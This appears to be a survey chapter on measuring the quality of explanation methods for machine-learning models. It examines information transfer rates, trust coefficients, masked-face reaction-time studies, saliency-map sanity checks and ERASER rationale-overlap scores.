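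1. The quality of an explanation method should not depend on the task or the model.
2. The quality of an explanation method should capture intuitive understanding.
3. Faster and more accurate decisions indicate intuitive understanding.

Some tasks and models are easier to explain than others, so Schmidt and Biessmann keep both the same when comparing two methods. They use speed and accuracy mostly because anyone can time an answer and check it. They offer no separate evidence that faster, more accurate answers reflect better understanding of a model, so the case for that link depends on how convincing the experiments are.

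### Measuring agreement in bits

Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, usually measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. If a model labels half of all film reviews positive, its label for the next review is uncertain by one bit. Knowing a worker's answer removes all of that uncertainty if the worker always agrees with the model, and none if the worker clicks at random.

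For human labels H and model labels M, the formula is

I(H; M) = Σ p(h, m) × log₂ [p(h, m) / (p(h) × p(m))]

The sum covers every possible pair of labels. The term p(h, m) is the share of texts that people label h and the model labels m, while p(h) and p(m) are the overall shares of each label. The fraction compares how often a pair occurs with how often it would occur by chance. Dividing by the average response time t, in seconds, gives the rate:

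information transfer rate = I(H; M) / t

Suppose the two labels are equally common and a worker agrees with the model on 90 per cent of texts, with the disagreements split evenly. Worker and model both choose "positive" for 45 per cent of texts, compared with 25 per cent by chance. This outcome contributes 0.45 × log₂(0.45/0.25), or about 0.38 bits, and agreement on "negative" contributes the same. Each kind of disagreement covers 5 per cent of texts and contributes about −0.12 bits. The total is 0.53 bits per text, so a worker who takes 10 seconds per text has a rate of 0.053 bits per second.

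The same calculation for some other invented workers gives:

| Agreement with the model | Seconds per text | Bits per text | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.531 | 0.053 |
| 75% | 3.55 | 0.189 | 0.053 |
| 50% | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 10 | 1 | 0.100 |
| 0% | 10 | 1 | 0.100 |

Random clicking has an information transfer rate of zero at any speed, which fixes the main fault in the score that Lage and colleagues used in 2018. Two invented trees illustrated that fault. The one people read correctly 95 per cent of the time now scores 0.036 bits per second, while the faster but confusing one scores 0.002.

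The workers with 90 and 75 per cent agreement have the same rate, but the difference between them would matter to most employers. In 100 seconds, the worker with 90 per cent agreement labels 10 texts and disagrees with the model on 1, while the faster worker labels about 28 and disagrees on 7. The rate alone doesn't show this difference, so reports still have to include agreement and time.

A worker who always gives the opposite label scores as high as one who always agrees, because mutual information measures how well one set of labels predicts another, and a perfectly reversed set predicts perfectly. Accuracy figures would reveal a worker who had mixed up the buttons. But an explanation that reliably misled people into choosing the wrong label would also get a high rate, even though their answers would not show understanding.

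The rate is popular in research on brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain signals into commands. Arslan and Sinha (2023), in *Information Transfer Rate in BCIs*, point out that these researchers usually assume equally likely inputs and symmetrical errors. The table above is based on the same assumptions. Schmidt and Biessmann's formula doesn't need either one, because it uses the shares observed in the data.

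### Labelling books and film reviews

Schmidt and Biessmann tried the rate on two tasks. In one, workers read a book's product description and chose one of nine categories. In the other, they labelled an IMDb film review positive or negative. There were 1,024 reviews, 128 for each star rating from one to four and from seven to ten.

The model for both tasks was a logistic regression, which gives each word a weight for each label, adds up the weights of the words in the text, and converts the totals into probabilities. It ignores word order. The method was already old and simple in 2019, but it still predicted about 86 per cent of book categories and 87 per cent of film labels correctly on texts it had not seen in training.

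The two explanation methods were LIME, which made 2,500 altered copies of each text, and COVAR, named after covariance, a measure of how much two quantities rise and fall together. COVAR uses all the test texts at once and gives a word a high score for a label if the model tends to predict that label for texts containing the word. To explain a particular text, it takes the label with the highest predicted probability and ranks the words by their scores for that label, adjusted for how prominent each word is in the text. COVAR took about 0.014 seconds per text, while LIME took 0.75.

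LIME and COVAR each highlighted three words in yellow. Nine workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk labelled each text, and the researchers randomly assigned each annotation to LIME, COVAR or no highlights. The text appeared only when the worker clicked a start button, which also started the timer.

| | No highlights | LIME | COVAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books: correct category | 61.7% | 64.5% | 65.9% |
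| Books: seconds | 8.67 | 8.10 | 8.12 |
| Books: rate, model's labels | 0.156 | 0.179 | 0.189 |
| Books: rate, true labels | 0.165 | 0.187 | 0.197 |
| Films: correct label | 78.0% | 81.7% | 84.5% |
| Films: seconds | 8.91 | 7.18 | 6.66 |
| Films: rate, model's labels | 0.020 | 0.045 | 0.072 |
| Films: rate, true labels | 0.028 | 0.047 | 0.060 |

Highlights made workers faster and more accurate on both tasks, and both differences were statistically significant. On film reviews, COVAR raised the rate for the model's labels to 3.6 times its value without highlights. The researchers tested accuracy and time separately but gave no margin of error for the rates, so it is hard to tell how reliable COVAR's lead over LIME is. Bhan, Achache and colleagues (2023) adapted this design in *Evaluating Self-Attention Interpretability Through Human-Grounded Experimental Protocol* and thought the original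 statistical analysis was too weak to establish its conclusion.

Schmidt and Biessmann also calculated the information transfer rate for the true labels. For film reviews it more than doubled with COVAR, which they describe as more than doubling productivity. However, the number of correct labels per minute rose by 45 per cent, from about 5.3 to 7.6. The information transfer rate rose more because increasing accuracy from 78 to 84.5 per cent adds more than half to the information in each label. Someone paying for labels would probably care more about the number of correct labels.

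The figures for books and films should not be compared directly either. Without highlights, the rate for books was almost eight times the rate for films, although workers got fewer books right. A choice among nine equally common categories can carry up to 3.2 bits, compared with 1 bit for a choice between two. It is safer to follow Schmidt and Biessmann's own rule of keeping the task and model constant, although they present bits per second as a unit that makes comparison across tasks easier.

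As a check, they ran a separate experiment on the book task with randomly chosen words highlighted in yellow. The rate was 4.5 per cent lower than with no highlights, so highlighting alone does not help. They didn't repeat this check on film reviews, where the gains were largest.

### Help with the task or understanding of the model

Workers were told to give the correct category or sentiment. They never saw the model's predictions and did not know a model existed, so they were not doing forward simulation. Highlighting the word "tedious" can help someone identify the correct sentiment without teaching them anything about a model.

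The size of this problem depends on how often the model is right. A reader who knew nothing about the model but labelled every film review correctly would convey 0.44 bits per review about a model that is correct 87 per cent of the time. If this reader took 5 seconds per review, the rate would be 0.089 bits per second, higher than any rate for film reviews in the experiment. So a high rate alone can't show that people understand the model.

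Schmidt and Biessmann would reply that the overlap is deliberate. They hold that good explanations agree with human intuitions, and that people reproduce a model's decisions faster and more accurately when the explanations are better. Because workers need no special instructions, a company can collect the measurements in the background of an ordinary labelling job. User studies that teach people to read a rule set are harder to run at that scale.

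The film results give this reply some support. Multiplying the COVAR rate by the average time gives 0.48 bits per review. This is slightly more than the perfect reader could convey, even though the workers labelled only 84.5 per cent of reviews correctly. If the model was right on about 87 per cent of the sampled reviews, as it was on the full test set, the workers' mistakes coincided with the model's more often than ordinary misreading would explain, so they must have picked up something about its output beyond the true label.

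The workers may have picked up little more than the label itself. COVAR chooses words that go with the label the model predicts, so if "charming", "superb" and "delight" are highlighted in yellow in a mixed review, a worker in a hurry will choose "positive" without needing to know how the model weighs words or what it would do if one of them were missing. An explanation that only printed the model's label above the text would score higher than every other method. A worker who copied that label in one second would transfer one bit per second without learning anything about how the model reached its decision.

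### The trust coefficient

Schmidt and Biessmann were aware that people might follow a model into its errors, and they proposed a second measure to detect it:

trust coefficient = rate for the model's labels / rate for the true labels

They interpret a value above 1 as a sign that people rely too much on the model, and a value below 1 as a sign that people rely more on their own judgement. They also say the coefficient reflects how long people take to decide. But both rates are calculated from the same answers and the same average response time, so the time cancels out and only the ratio of the two amounts of mutual information remains.

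| | Random highlights | No highlights | LIME | COVAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 0.673 | 0.946 | 0.956 | 0.959 |
| Films | not tested | 0.713 | 0.961 | 1.215 |

Only COVAR on film reviews exceeded 1. Schmidt and Biessmann conclude that workers in that condition trusted the model too much, although "trust" is an odd word here because the workers didn't know there was a model. They followed highlights that pointed to the model's label.

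The same result therefore counts in favour of COVAR on one measure and against it on the other. The two findings are compatible because an explanation can be both easy to follow and too persuasive. But the rate is a poor target for someone designing explanations, because past a certain point the easiest way to raise it is to get people to repeat the model's mistakes.

Miller (2022), in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, interprets a coefficient of 1 as perfectly calibrated trust and anything lower as unwarranted distrust. The arithmetic doesn't support this interpretation. The perfect reader conveys one bit about the true labels and 0.44 about the model's, so a person who is never wrong gets a coefficient of 0.44 and would look badly distrustful. A worker who always copied the film model would score about 2.3, and so would one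 who always contradicted it.

A value above 1 is still a useful warning, because people whose errors are unrelated to the model's can't score above 1, however accurate they are. Values below 1 are much harder to interpret, because they depend on how accurate the people and the model are as well as on how much the people follow the model.

The random-highlight result is harder to interpret. The coefficient fell from 0.946 to 0.673, which means that at least one of the two rates changed by about a third, yet the reported drop in the rate was only 4.5 per cent. The separate experiment may have had a different baseline, but Schmidt and Biessmann don't explain the gap.

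Miller also objects that the coefficient measures agreement instead of reliance, because the workers never had to decide whether to use the model. Miller suggests giving people some experience with the model, then showing them the task without the model's answer or explanation and letting them choose whether to answer it themselves or hand it over. That would measure trust more directly, though someone can delegate sensibly without being able to predict any of the model's outputs.

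### When workers could see the prediction

It's simpler to separate the texts the model got right from those it got wrong. Schmidt and Biessmann later did this in *Calibrating Human-AI Collaboration*, where 248 Mechanical Turk workers each labelled the same 50 IMDb reviews, chosen so that the model was right on 80 per cent of them. One group saw only the text, a second also saw the model's prediction and three words highlighted by COVAR, and a third saw all of this plus the model's confidence.

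This time the additional information did not make workers significantly more accurate, but it made them agree with the model significantly more often. The effect came mainly from the reviews the model got wrong, where workers shown the prediction and highlights chose the model's label more often and the true label less often. The change was not significant on the reviews the model got right.

The workers saw the highlights and the prediction together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. It does suggest why workers became more accurate in 2019. The model then was more accurate than the unaided workers, at 87 against 78 per cent on films and 86 against 62 per cent on books, so anything that drew workers towards its labels tended to make them more accurate too. In the later experiment, the model was right about as often as people usually are on such reviews, and following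 it did not make workers more accurate.

The effect also varied with the workers' attitude to risk. Before labelling any reviews, they chose between a safe payment and a series of gambles. Those who avoided risk were more easily drawn towards the model's predictions than those who accepted it. A rate or trust coefficient measured on one group of workers may therefore not hold for another, even with the same texts and highlights.

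### The rate with language models

Logistic regression on single words is very different from the models that people now want explained. The rate has rarely been used with newer models, and those uses are several years old. *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (2021) applied the same approach to images. *More Than Words* (2021), by Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues including Biessmann, applied it to text with BERT, a 2018 language model that takes each word's context into account.

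Zafar and colleagues compared highlighted words with highlighted sentences, using SHAP to choose what to highlight. SHAP estimates a word's importance from how much adding it to different combinations of the other words changes the model's score. In both conditions they highlighted a tenth of the text. Workers on the crowdsourcing site Toloka labelled either 50 IMDb reviews as positive or negative, or 50 Wikipedia articles as promotional or neutral.

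| | No highlights | Words | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films: correct label | 87% | 80% | 84% |
| Films: rate, true labels | 0.009 | 0.005 | 0.009 |
| Wikipedia: correct label | 62% | 61% | 65% |
| Wikipedia: rate, true labels | 0.0014 | 0.0007 | 0.0018 |

In 2019, word highlights more than doubled the information transfer rate for the model's labels on film reviews, but in the later study they nearly halved the rate for the true labels. Zafar and colleagues suggest that explanations help less when the task is already easy, and their unaided workers labelled 87 per cent of film reviews correctly, compared with 78 per cent in the earlier study. Highlighting a tenth of an average IMDb review also marks about 23 words, which creates much more clutter than the three marked in the earlier study. The two studies also differed in the model, the workers and the explanation method, so it is unclear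 which difference reversed the result.

The differences on Wikipedia articles are less certain than they appear from the rates. The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, and each condition had only 12 to 15 workers, with 50 texts per worker. The spread between workers' rates was about as large as the rates.

Zafar and colleagues deliberately calculated the rate against the true labels. BERT was right on 92 per cent of film reviews and 94 per cent of Wikipedia articles, so they considered predicting its output almost equivalent to finding the correct answer. They also thought correct answers mattered more in practice, since people often use explanations to help them label data. That is a good reason to measure how much explanations help with the task, but it means they can no longer claim to measure how well people understand the model.

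They also checked the highlights against BERT itself by removing text in order of importance until its label changed. On film reviews, this took about 15 per cent of the text when they removed single words and 61 per cent when they removed whole sentences. By this test, the words were closer to what BERT relied on, but people worked better with sentences. Sentences are bound to do worse on the test because they include unimportant words.

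Bhan and colleagues recorded response times and accuracy but did not combine them. Their model was DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Models of this family calculate attention, numbers that determine how much each word draws on every other word. They also add a marker at the start of the text, and the classifier predicts a label from the model's final representation of that marker. Bhan and colleagues proposed CLS-A, a method that scores each word by the average attention from the marker to that word in the last layer.

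The participants were 100 employees of a data science consulting firm. Fifty of them labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and two groups of 25 sorted films by genre, telling horror from comedy or action from drama. Each person labelled 100 texts in which words with higher importance scores were shaded a darker blue. For each text, the software randomly chose whether the scores came from CLS-A, LIME or SHAP, or were random.

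The rates in this table come from applying the formula for balanced labels and symmetrical errors to the published averages.

| | | CLS-A | LIME | SHAP | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (sentiment) | Seconds | 10.52 | 10.83 | 10.74 | 11.21 |
| | Correct | 96.1% | 96.4% | 95.4% | 95.2% |
| | Approximate rate | 0.072 | 0.072 | 0.068 | 0.064 |
| Experiment 2 (genre) | Seconds | 9.13 | 8.72 | 8.74 | 8.79 |
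| | Correct | 80.9% | 79.1% | 80.4% | 79.9% |
| | Approximate rate | 0.032 | 0.030 | 0.033 | 0.031 |
| Experiment 3 (genre) | Seconds | 10.85 | 11.25 | 11.66 | 12.28 |
| | Correct | 85.9% | 84.9% | 80.0% | 83.0% |
| | Approximate rate | 0.038 | 0.034 | 0.024 | 0.028 |

In Experiments 1 and 3, people answered significantly faster with CLS-A than with random shading. In Experiment 2, none of the methods differed significantly from random shading, and CLS-A had the longest average time of the four. The small number of participants doesn't fully explain this, because Experiment 3 had just as many.

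Experiment 3 also shows why speed and accuracy should be combined. People were faster with SHAP than with random shading but made more mistakes, and SHAP ranks last by approximate information transfer rate.

Random shading is a weak baseline, because it may slow readers down. The experiments had no plain-text condition, so they can't show whether any method was better than leaving the text unmarked. Bhan and colleagues also used only texts that the model had classified correctly, so the model's label always matched the correct one, and the trust coefficient would have been 1 whatever the participants had learned.

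No study appears to have used the rate with recent large language models. The calculation would be the same for a model that only sorts texts into categories. But people mostly use current models to write answers, and a written answer isn't one of a few labels whose frequencies a researcher can count. A researcher would first have to choose a question with a few possible outcomes, such as whether the model will refuse a request, and then ask people to predict the outcome.

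## Reaction times on partly masked faces

People take in a picture much faster than a paragraph, so timing them on images requires a different experimental design from timing them on film reviews. In *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (2019), Biessmann and Refiano made recognition harder by hiding most of each picture and revealing it in stages. Psychophysics studies how perception depends on the strength of a stimulus, in this case the share of visible pixels. A shorter workshop version, *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning* (2021), reports part of the same experiment. Biessmann and Refiano analysed accuracy and reaction time (their term for response time) separately rather than combining them into an information transfer rate.

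### Three ways to reveal a face

The photographs showed angry or happy faces. Biessmann and Refiano avoided ordinary photographs of objects because explanations for those often just show where the object is. The model was EmoPy, an open-source program that predicts facial expressions. Three saliency methods scored how much each pixel mattered to its output:

- The gradient is the sensitivity to small pixel changes that Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman used for their saliency maps.
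- Layerwise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the network, dividing it at each layer among the units that contributed to it.
- Guided backpropagation calculates the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the layers, so that only signals pushing the output up remain.

The software kept the highest-scoring pixels and masked the rest. Each face appeared ten times in a row, with 5, 6, 8, 11, 15, 19, 26, 34, 45 and finally 60 per cent of its pixels visible. Each time, the worker chose anger, happiness or "I don't know".

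Sixty-two workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk each saw 300 images, with ten photographs shown in ten steps for each of three methods. The task was meant to take about 10 minutes, or 2 seconds per image. Workers went through the same ten photographs three times, and by the end of the first series for a photograph they had seen most of the face. The random order of the series spread this advantage across the methods, but a worker who remembered a face could answer quickly and correctly whatever the mask showed.

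### A clear ranking from people but not from the model

Workers were most accurate with guided backpropagation, followed by LRP and then the gradient. The gap was widest when about 15 per cent of the pixels were visible. At 60 per cent, everyone recognised the expression with all three methods.

Part of this gap came from how willing people were to answer. With 6 to 15 per cent of pixels visible, almost twice as many workers named an emotion with guided backpropagation as with the gradient. Accuracy at the smallest steps was about 20 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two emotions, so "I don't know" must have counted as a wrong answer. Answering more often therefore raises the accuracy score, even if the answers are no better.

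Biessmann and Refiano also computed an automatic score by giving the same masked images to EmoPy and measuring how well it predicted the expression. No method consistently scored highest, and the gradient, which was worst for people, sometimes did. They conclude that automatic scores do not represent what is useful to people, and the full title of the workshop version says that the two kinds of measure "are not correlated".

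That conclusion is too broad, because the automatic score compared EmoPy's output with the true expression. If EmoPy misclassifies a happy face as angry, a faithful explanation keeps the pixels that led to the error, and EmoPy will probably make the same error on the masked image. This would lower the explanation's score even though the explanation is faithful. Comparing EmoPy's output on the masked image with its output on the full photograph would have avoided the problem.

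### Why a short time has two opposite meanings

Reaction times rose slightly and then fell as more of the face became visible:

| Pixels visible | What most workers did | Reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| About 5% | Gave up because they could not tell | Short |
| About 15% | Tried to work out the expression | Longest |
| 45–60% | Repeated a label they had already given | Short |

Biessmann and Refiano interpret the peak as a sign of greater mental effort. But a short reaction time can mean either that a worker found the explanation easy to use or that they learned nothing from it. A worker who sees a few grey specks and clicks "I don't know" after one second has the same reaction time as one who sees a smile and clicks "happiness" just as quickly.

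Methods are hard to compare by reaction time, even when the same share of pixels is visible, because a better explanation can raise or lower the average. Suppose a better mask reveals a hint of a mouth when 8 per cent of pixels are visible. Workers who would have given up now have something to study, so they take longer. At 26 per cent, the same method may help them recognise the expression sooner.

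The last part of the fall has a simpler cause. The same face kept reappearing, so many workers had already decided and clicked the same button again. Timing only the first correct label in each series would remove these repeated clicks and the "I don't know" answers, although some lucky guesses would remain.

The alien experiments had less of this problem because they offered no "I don't know" button and the researchers analysed times only for correct answers. Biessmann and Refiano call accuracy the most important measure for their purposes. The workshop version leaves out the reaction-time results.

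### What the ranking says about a weak model

EmoPy's average F1 score was 0.59 on the collection's 114 angry and happy faces. The published figures imply that it labelled 67 of them correctly, while a program that always answered "happiness" would have got 69 right.

Biessmann and Refiano describe this performance as competitive for the task and note that all three methods explained the same model. Using the same model makes the comparison between methods fair, but accuracy still doesn't measure how well people understand EmoPy. Someone who recognised all 114 expressions would disagree with EmoPy on 47 of them. Their labels would provide only about 0.013 bits of information per face about EmoPy's labels, compared with 0.44 bits per review for someone who labelled every film review correctly.

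Biessmann and Refiano also analysed separately the faces EmoPy got wrong. When 6 to 19 per cent of pixels were visible, workers tended to give the model's wrong answer more often with guided backpropagation than with the other methods. Biessmann and Refiano interpret this as people following the model even when it was wrong, as Schmidt and Biessmann had found with film reviews.

People's greater willingness to answer could produce the same pattern. With only two emotions, anyone who mislabels a face that EmoPy also mislabelled automatically agrees with EmoPy. Two invented groups of 100 answers to such faces show the effect:

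| | Gradient | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 70 | 40 |
| Correct emotion | 18 | 36 |
| Wrong emotion, same as the model | 12 | 24 |
| Wrong answers among emotions named | 40% | 40% |

Accuracy and agreement with the model's wrong prediction both double, although people who name an emotion are no more likely to agree with the model. A fairer test would count only the answers that name an emotion and check whether people made more mistakes on faces EmoPy got wrong than on equally difficult faces it got right.

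### Maps that survive random weights

If guided backpropagation helped people because it revealed something about EmoPy, its maps should depend on what EmoPy had learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this dependence in other networks by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another from the output down, and comparing the new saliency maps with the originals. Randomizing the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the trained network should change substantially.

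The gradient and Grad-CAM passed this test. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps did not change, however many layers the researchers randomised. Its maps also looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp transitions in an image without using any model.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, later confirmed a bug in the original code that had kept the maps identical when randomisation reached the early layers. In their corrected version, randomising the last layer, which determines the network's final prediction, still didn't change the guided backpropagation map, so the bug had exaggerated the failure without causing it.

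Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved why this can happen in a network with random weights. Each filter in the first layer holds a small random pattern and responds to a patch of the image only if the pattern points in roughly the same direction as the patch. Guided backpropagation adds up the patterns of the filters that responded, keeping only those that raise the output. Because all these patterns lean towards the patch, their random differences average out and the sum looks like the patch. With enough filters,

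guided backpropagation map ≈ original image

for every label the network could give. The plain gradient also includes the filters that lower the output, which cancel the resemblance and leave noise. Trained networks are more complicated, but Nie and colleagues saw similar behaviour in one. Given a photograph of a tabby cat, it produced almost the same guided backpropagation map whichever label they asked it to explain.

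LRP falls between the other two methods in how strongly it depends on a network's learned weights. Biessmann and Refiano used a preset that counts only positive contributions in the convolutional layers, according to the description of the same software in *Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2021). Sixt and colleagues tested a closely related version on an image network. When they randomised the weights, its maps changed mostly in the brightness of broad regions, and the fine structure stayed intact. People's ranking of the three methods on faces is therefore roughly the reverse of their ranking by dependence on the weights.

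Some researchers think the randomisation test is too harsh on guided backpropagation. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that a method producing pure noise would get an excellent score, because its maps before and after randomisation would have almost nothing in common. They also found that guided backpropagation and LRP clearly beat the gradient on another test, which blurs the highlighted parts of an image and measures how much the model's output drops. The two tests disagree partly because randomising the top layers leaves the lower ones intact. If those lower layers don't respond to a smooth patch of grass, a faithful map shouldn't highlight it before or after randomisation.

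Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, offer a theory that fits both sets of results. They argue that these maps show which information from the image the network uses, rather than how much each pixel matters. Blurring that information changes the output, but randomising the weights barely changes the map. The result can also depend on the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), guided backpropagation and the plain gradient did equally well in a modified test on specially designed tasks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a guide to reporting such methods, treats passing the randomisation test as necessary but not sufficient for an explanation.

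These objections don't show that the face experiment measured understanding of EmoPy. A map that traces the edges of a mouth and eyes could help people recognise an expression even if EmoPy had learned nothing. Biessmann and Refiano could have tested this by giving EmoPy random weights, making new guided backpropagation masks and showing them to another group of workers. If accuracy had stayed the same, guided backpropagation's advantage over the gradient would not have depended on what EmoPy had learned.

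### Fixing the viewing time

Researchers can avoid the ambiguity in reaction times by setting in advance how long people see an image. People then can't shorten the time by giving up, and any difference between explanations has to appear in their answers. *SketchXplain* (Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues, 2026) used this approach with a method that explains predictions about facial expressions by drawing sketches.

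The method first predicts which facial muscle movements are present, such as a raised inner eyebrow or a wrinkled nose, and locates them in the photograph. It then draws 24 strokes, concentrated in those areas, and adjusts them until the sketch resembles both the photograph and the predicted label. CLIP, a separate model that can compare images with text, measures the resemblance.

In the main experiment, 176 online participants each completed 72 trials. In each trial, they looked at a cross for one second, random lines for 100 milliseconds, a face for between 33 and 167 milliseconds, and then random lines again. They then chose one of six expressions and up to three muscle movements they had seen. An earlier pilot with 80 people tested face display times of up to 500 milliseconds but found no significant differences among times of 167 milliseconds or longer.

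Zhang and colleagues compared six types of image. The table describes how often people chose the expression that the model had predicted:

| Image | Result |
|---|---|
| Plain photograph | Worse than SketchXplain and the outline at 33 milliseconds, but the upper limit at longer times |
| SketchXplain | Better than the ordinary sketch |
| Outline of the facial features | Better than the photograph at 33 milliseconds |
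| Ordinary sketch of the photograph | Worse than SketchXplain |
| Photograph showing only the important regions | Better than the heatmap alone |
| Grad-CAM heatmap alone | Worst, with no improvement at longer times |

People who saw only the heatmap mostly answered "neutral", whatever the expression. When participants had more than 33 milliseconds to look, they also recalled the muscle movements best from SketchXplain, not counting images that contained parts of the photograph.

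These results show that a sketch can communicate an expression quickly, but not that people understood the model. Zhang and colleagues asked participants which expression the image conveyed, and they acknowledge in a footnote that this is "subtly different" from asking people to predict the model's output. In an appendix, they nevertheless label the same measure "AI Simulatability", which suggests that participants did predict the output.

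The plain photograph contains no information about how the model works, yet at longer viewing times it set the upper limit for agreement with the model's label. People could match the model by recognising the face themselves, as with the film reviews. SketchXplain has a further advantage because it deliberately makes the sketch resemble the predicted label, much as COVAR's highlights pointed to the label.

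Very short viewing times also work only with familiar material. Zhang and colleagues tested their sketches on skin lesions too, where people had to judge signs of melanoma such as an irregular border. Participants would have needed substantial training for a timed experiment, so the researchers instead interviewed 10 people, who could look for as long as they liked. One of them found the sketches slower to understand than a simple outline.

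## Matching the words that people highlight

Overlap scores can reuse one set of human annotations, whereas timing experiments need new participants for every explanation they compare. Much of the later work on text uses the datasets and scoring rules of *ERASER*, so what its scores mean depends on who annotated those texts and what instructions they had.

### How seven datasets got their human rationales

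DeYoung and colleagues converted seven existing datasets to a common format. The lengths below count words and punctuation marks. Cohen's kappa measures how much annotators agree beyond chance, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Dataset | What the model decides | Average length | Share marked | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Whether a medical trial found that a treatment raised, lowered or did not affect an outcome | 4,761 | 1.3% | not measured |
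| BoolQ | The answer to a yes-or-no question about a Wikipedia passage | 3,583 | 6.6% | 0.62 |
| Movie Reviews | Whether a review is positive or negative | 774 | 9.4% | 0.71 |
| FEVER | Whether a source supports or refutes a claim | 327 | 20.0% | 0.85 |
| MultiRC | Whether an answer to a question about a passage is correct | 303 | 17.4% | 0.73 |
| CoS-E | Which of five answers to a common-sense question is right | 28 | 26.6% | 0.62 |
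| e-SNLI | Whether one sentence implies, contradicts or leaves open another | 16 | 27.3% | 0.74 |

DeYoung and colleagues paid people to mark all the evidence in parts of three datasets. Two fluent English speakers from the freelancing site Upwork marked 200 film reviews. Four medical professionals marked 125 trial reports, each of which took about 31 minutes and cost about $13. Mechanical Turk workers marked 199 BoolQ documents, with three workers per document, and each worker received $1.50 per document. A document took 21 minutes on average, so workers earned about $4.30 an hour, and the researchers say they had not intended to pay so little.

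People highlighted considerably more text when asked for all the evidence. The original rationales covered 7.5 per cent of the text in the film reviews set aside for validation, while the fuller ones, on 50 reviews, covered 19.1 per cent. On a typical review, an explanation that matched the fuller rationale exactly would have a precision of at most about 40 per cent when scored against the original rationale.

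Some of the agreement figures rest on little data. The kappa for FEVER comes from 24 documents that members of the research team annotated themselves. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues compared each of two annotators with the majority vote of the same two. Recall was 0.99 and precision 0.69, as one would expect if a word needed both votes to count. If so, the other annotator did not mark about 31 per cent of the words that one annotator marked, and comparing the two directly would give an F1 of about 0.69, well below the 0.80 measured against the majority.

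e-SNLI also allowed annotators to highlight words only in the second sentence when the first neither implied nor contradicted it. An explanation that highlights words in the first sentence of such a pair therefore counts as wrong, even if the model relied on those words.

### Token F1, IoU-F1 and graded scores

Token F1 is the ordinary F1 calculated word by word. In the film-review example it was 4/7, or about 0.57.

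IoU-F1 in *ERASER* is an F1 score that counts two stretches of text as a match if their IoU is above 0.5. DeYoung and colleagues wanted to allow small differences, because one extra word at the edge of a phrase prevents an exact match but usually doesn't change the meaning.

An explanation whose IoU falls below the threshold gets no credit for partial agreement. In the film-review example, the explanation ("plot", "tedious", "dull") had an IoU of 0.4 with the human rationale ("tedious", "wooden", "dull", "early"). Scored as a single selection, it gets 0, the same as an explanation that highlights only "the" and "and". If it had highlighted "wooden" instead of "plot", its IoU would have been 0.75 and its score would have been 1, a full match. The same change raises token F1 from 0.57 to 0.86.

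The two scores can also rank real models differently. DeYoung and colleagues tested a film-review model that computes its label only from the words it selects. They trained one version on just the labels and another on both the labels and the human rationales.

| Training | IoU-F1 | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels and human rationales | 0.124 | 0.285 |
| Labels only | 0.012 | 0.322 |

The version trained without human rationales scored higher on token F1 but ten times lower on IoU-F1. It probably picked scattered words, which can match individual words that an annotator highlighted without covering half of any highlighted phrase.

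Later papers use the name IoU-F1 for other calculations. Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, report the share of texts with an IoU of at least 0.5, which gives the film review 0. Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026), in *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, report the plain IoU, which gives 0.4. They also highlight every word that scores at or above the median, which is at least half the text. In a 17-word review, at least 9 words are highlighted, so even an explanation that ranked the annotator's four words highest couldn't score above 4/9.

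*Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the threshold in its main text, but its appendix gives the formula 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), which is equivalent to token F1. The paper's published values for IoU-F1 and token F1 differ, so it presumably used the threshold. Readers can't safely compare IoU-F1 values from two papers without checking the definitions.

For methods that give every word a graded score, DeYoung and colleagues use the area under the precision-recall curve. The calculation starts with the highest-scoring word, adds the others in order, and records precision and recall at each step. Suppose a method ranks the words of the film review like this:

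| Words highlighted so far | Did the annotator mark the last one? | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| tedious | Yes | 1/1 | 1/4 |
| + dull | Yes | 2/2 | 2/4 |
| + plot | No | 2/3 | 2/4 |
| + wooden | Yes | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| + ending | No | 3/5 | 3/4 |
| + early | Yes | 4/6 | 4/4 |

A common way to estimate the area is to average the precision at each "yes", which here gives (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.67) / 4 = 0.85. No one has to choose a cut-off, and "early" in sixth place still adds to the score.

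A random order of the 17 words would average about 0.35, so the area is hard to interpret without the random result for comparison. On CoS-E, LIME's area was 0.54, below the 0.59 for random scores. On film reviews, 0.54 would have beaten every method that DeYoung and colleagues tried. Attention did best there, at 0.42, compared with 0.28 for LIME and 0.26 for random scores.

### The case for counting matches

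Collecting three annotations for each BoolQ document cost about $900 in total. Anyone can score a new explanation method against these annotations for free, get the same result every time, and compare the method directly with earlier ones. Response times are much less stable, as the abandoned crowd pilot on decision trees showed.

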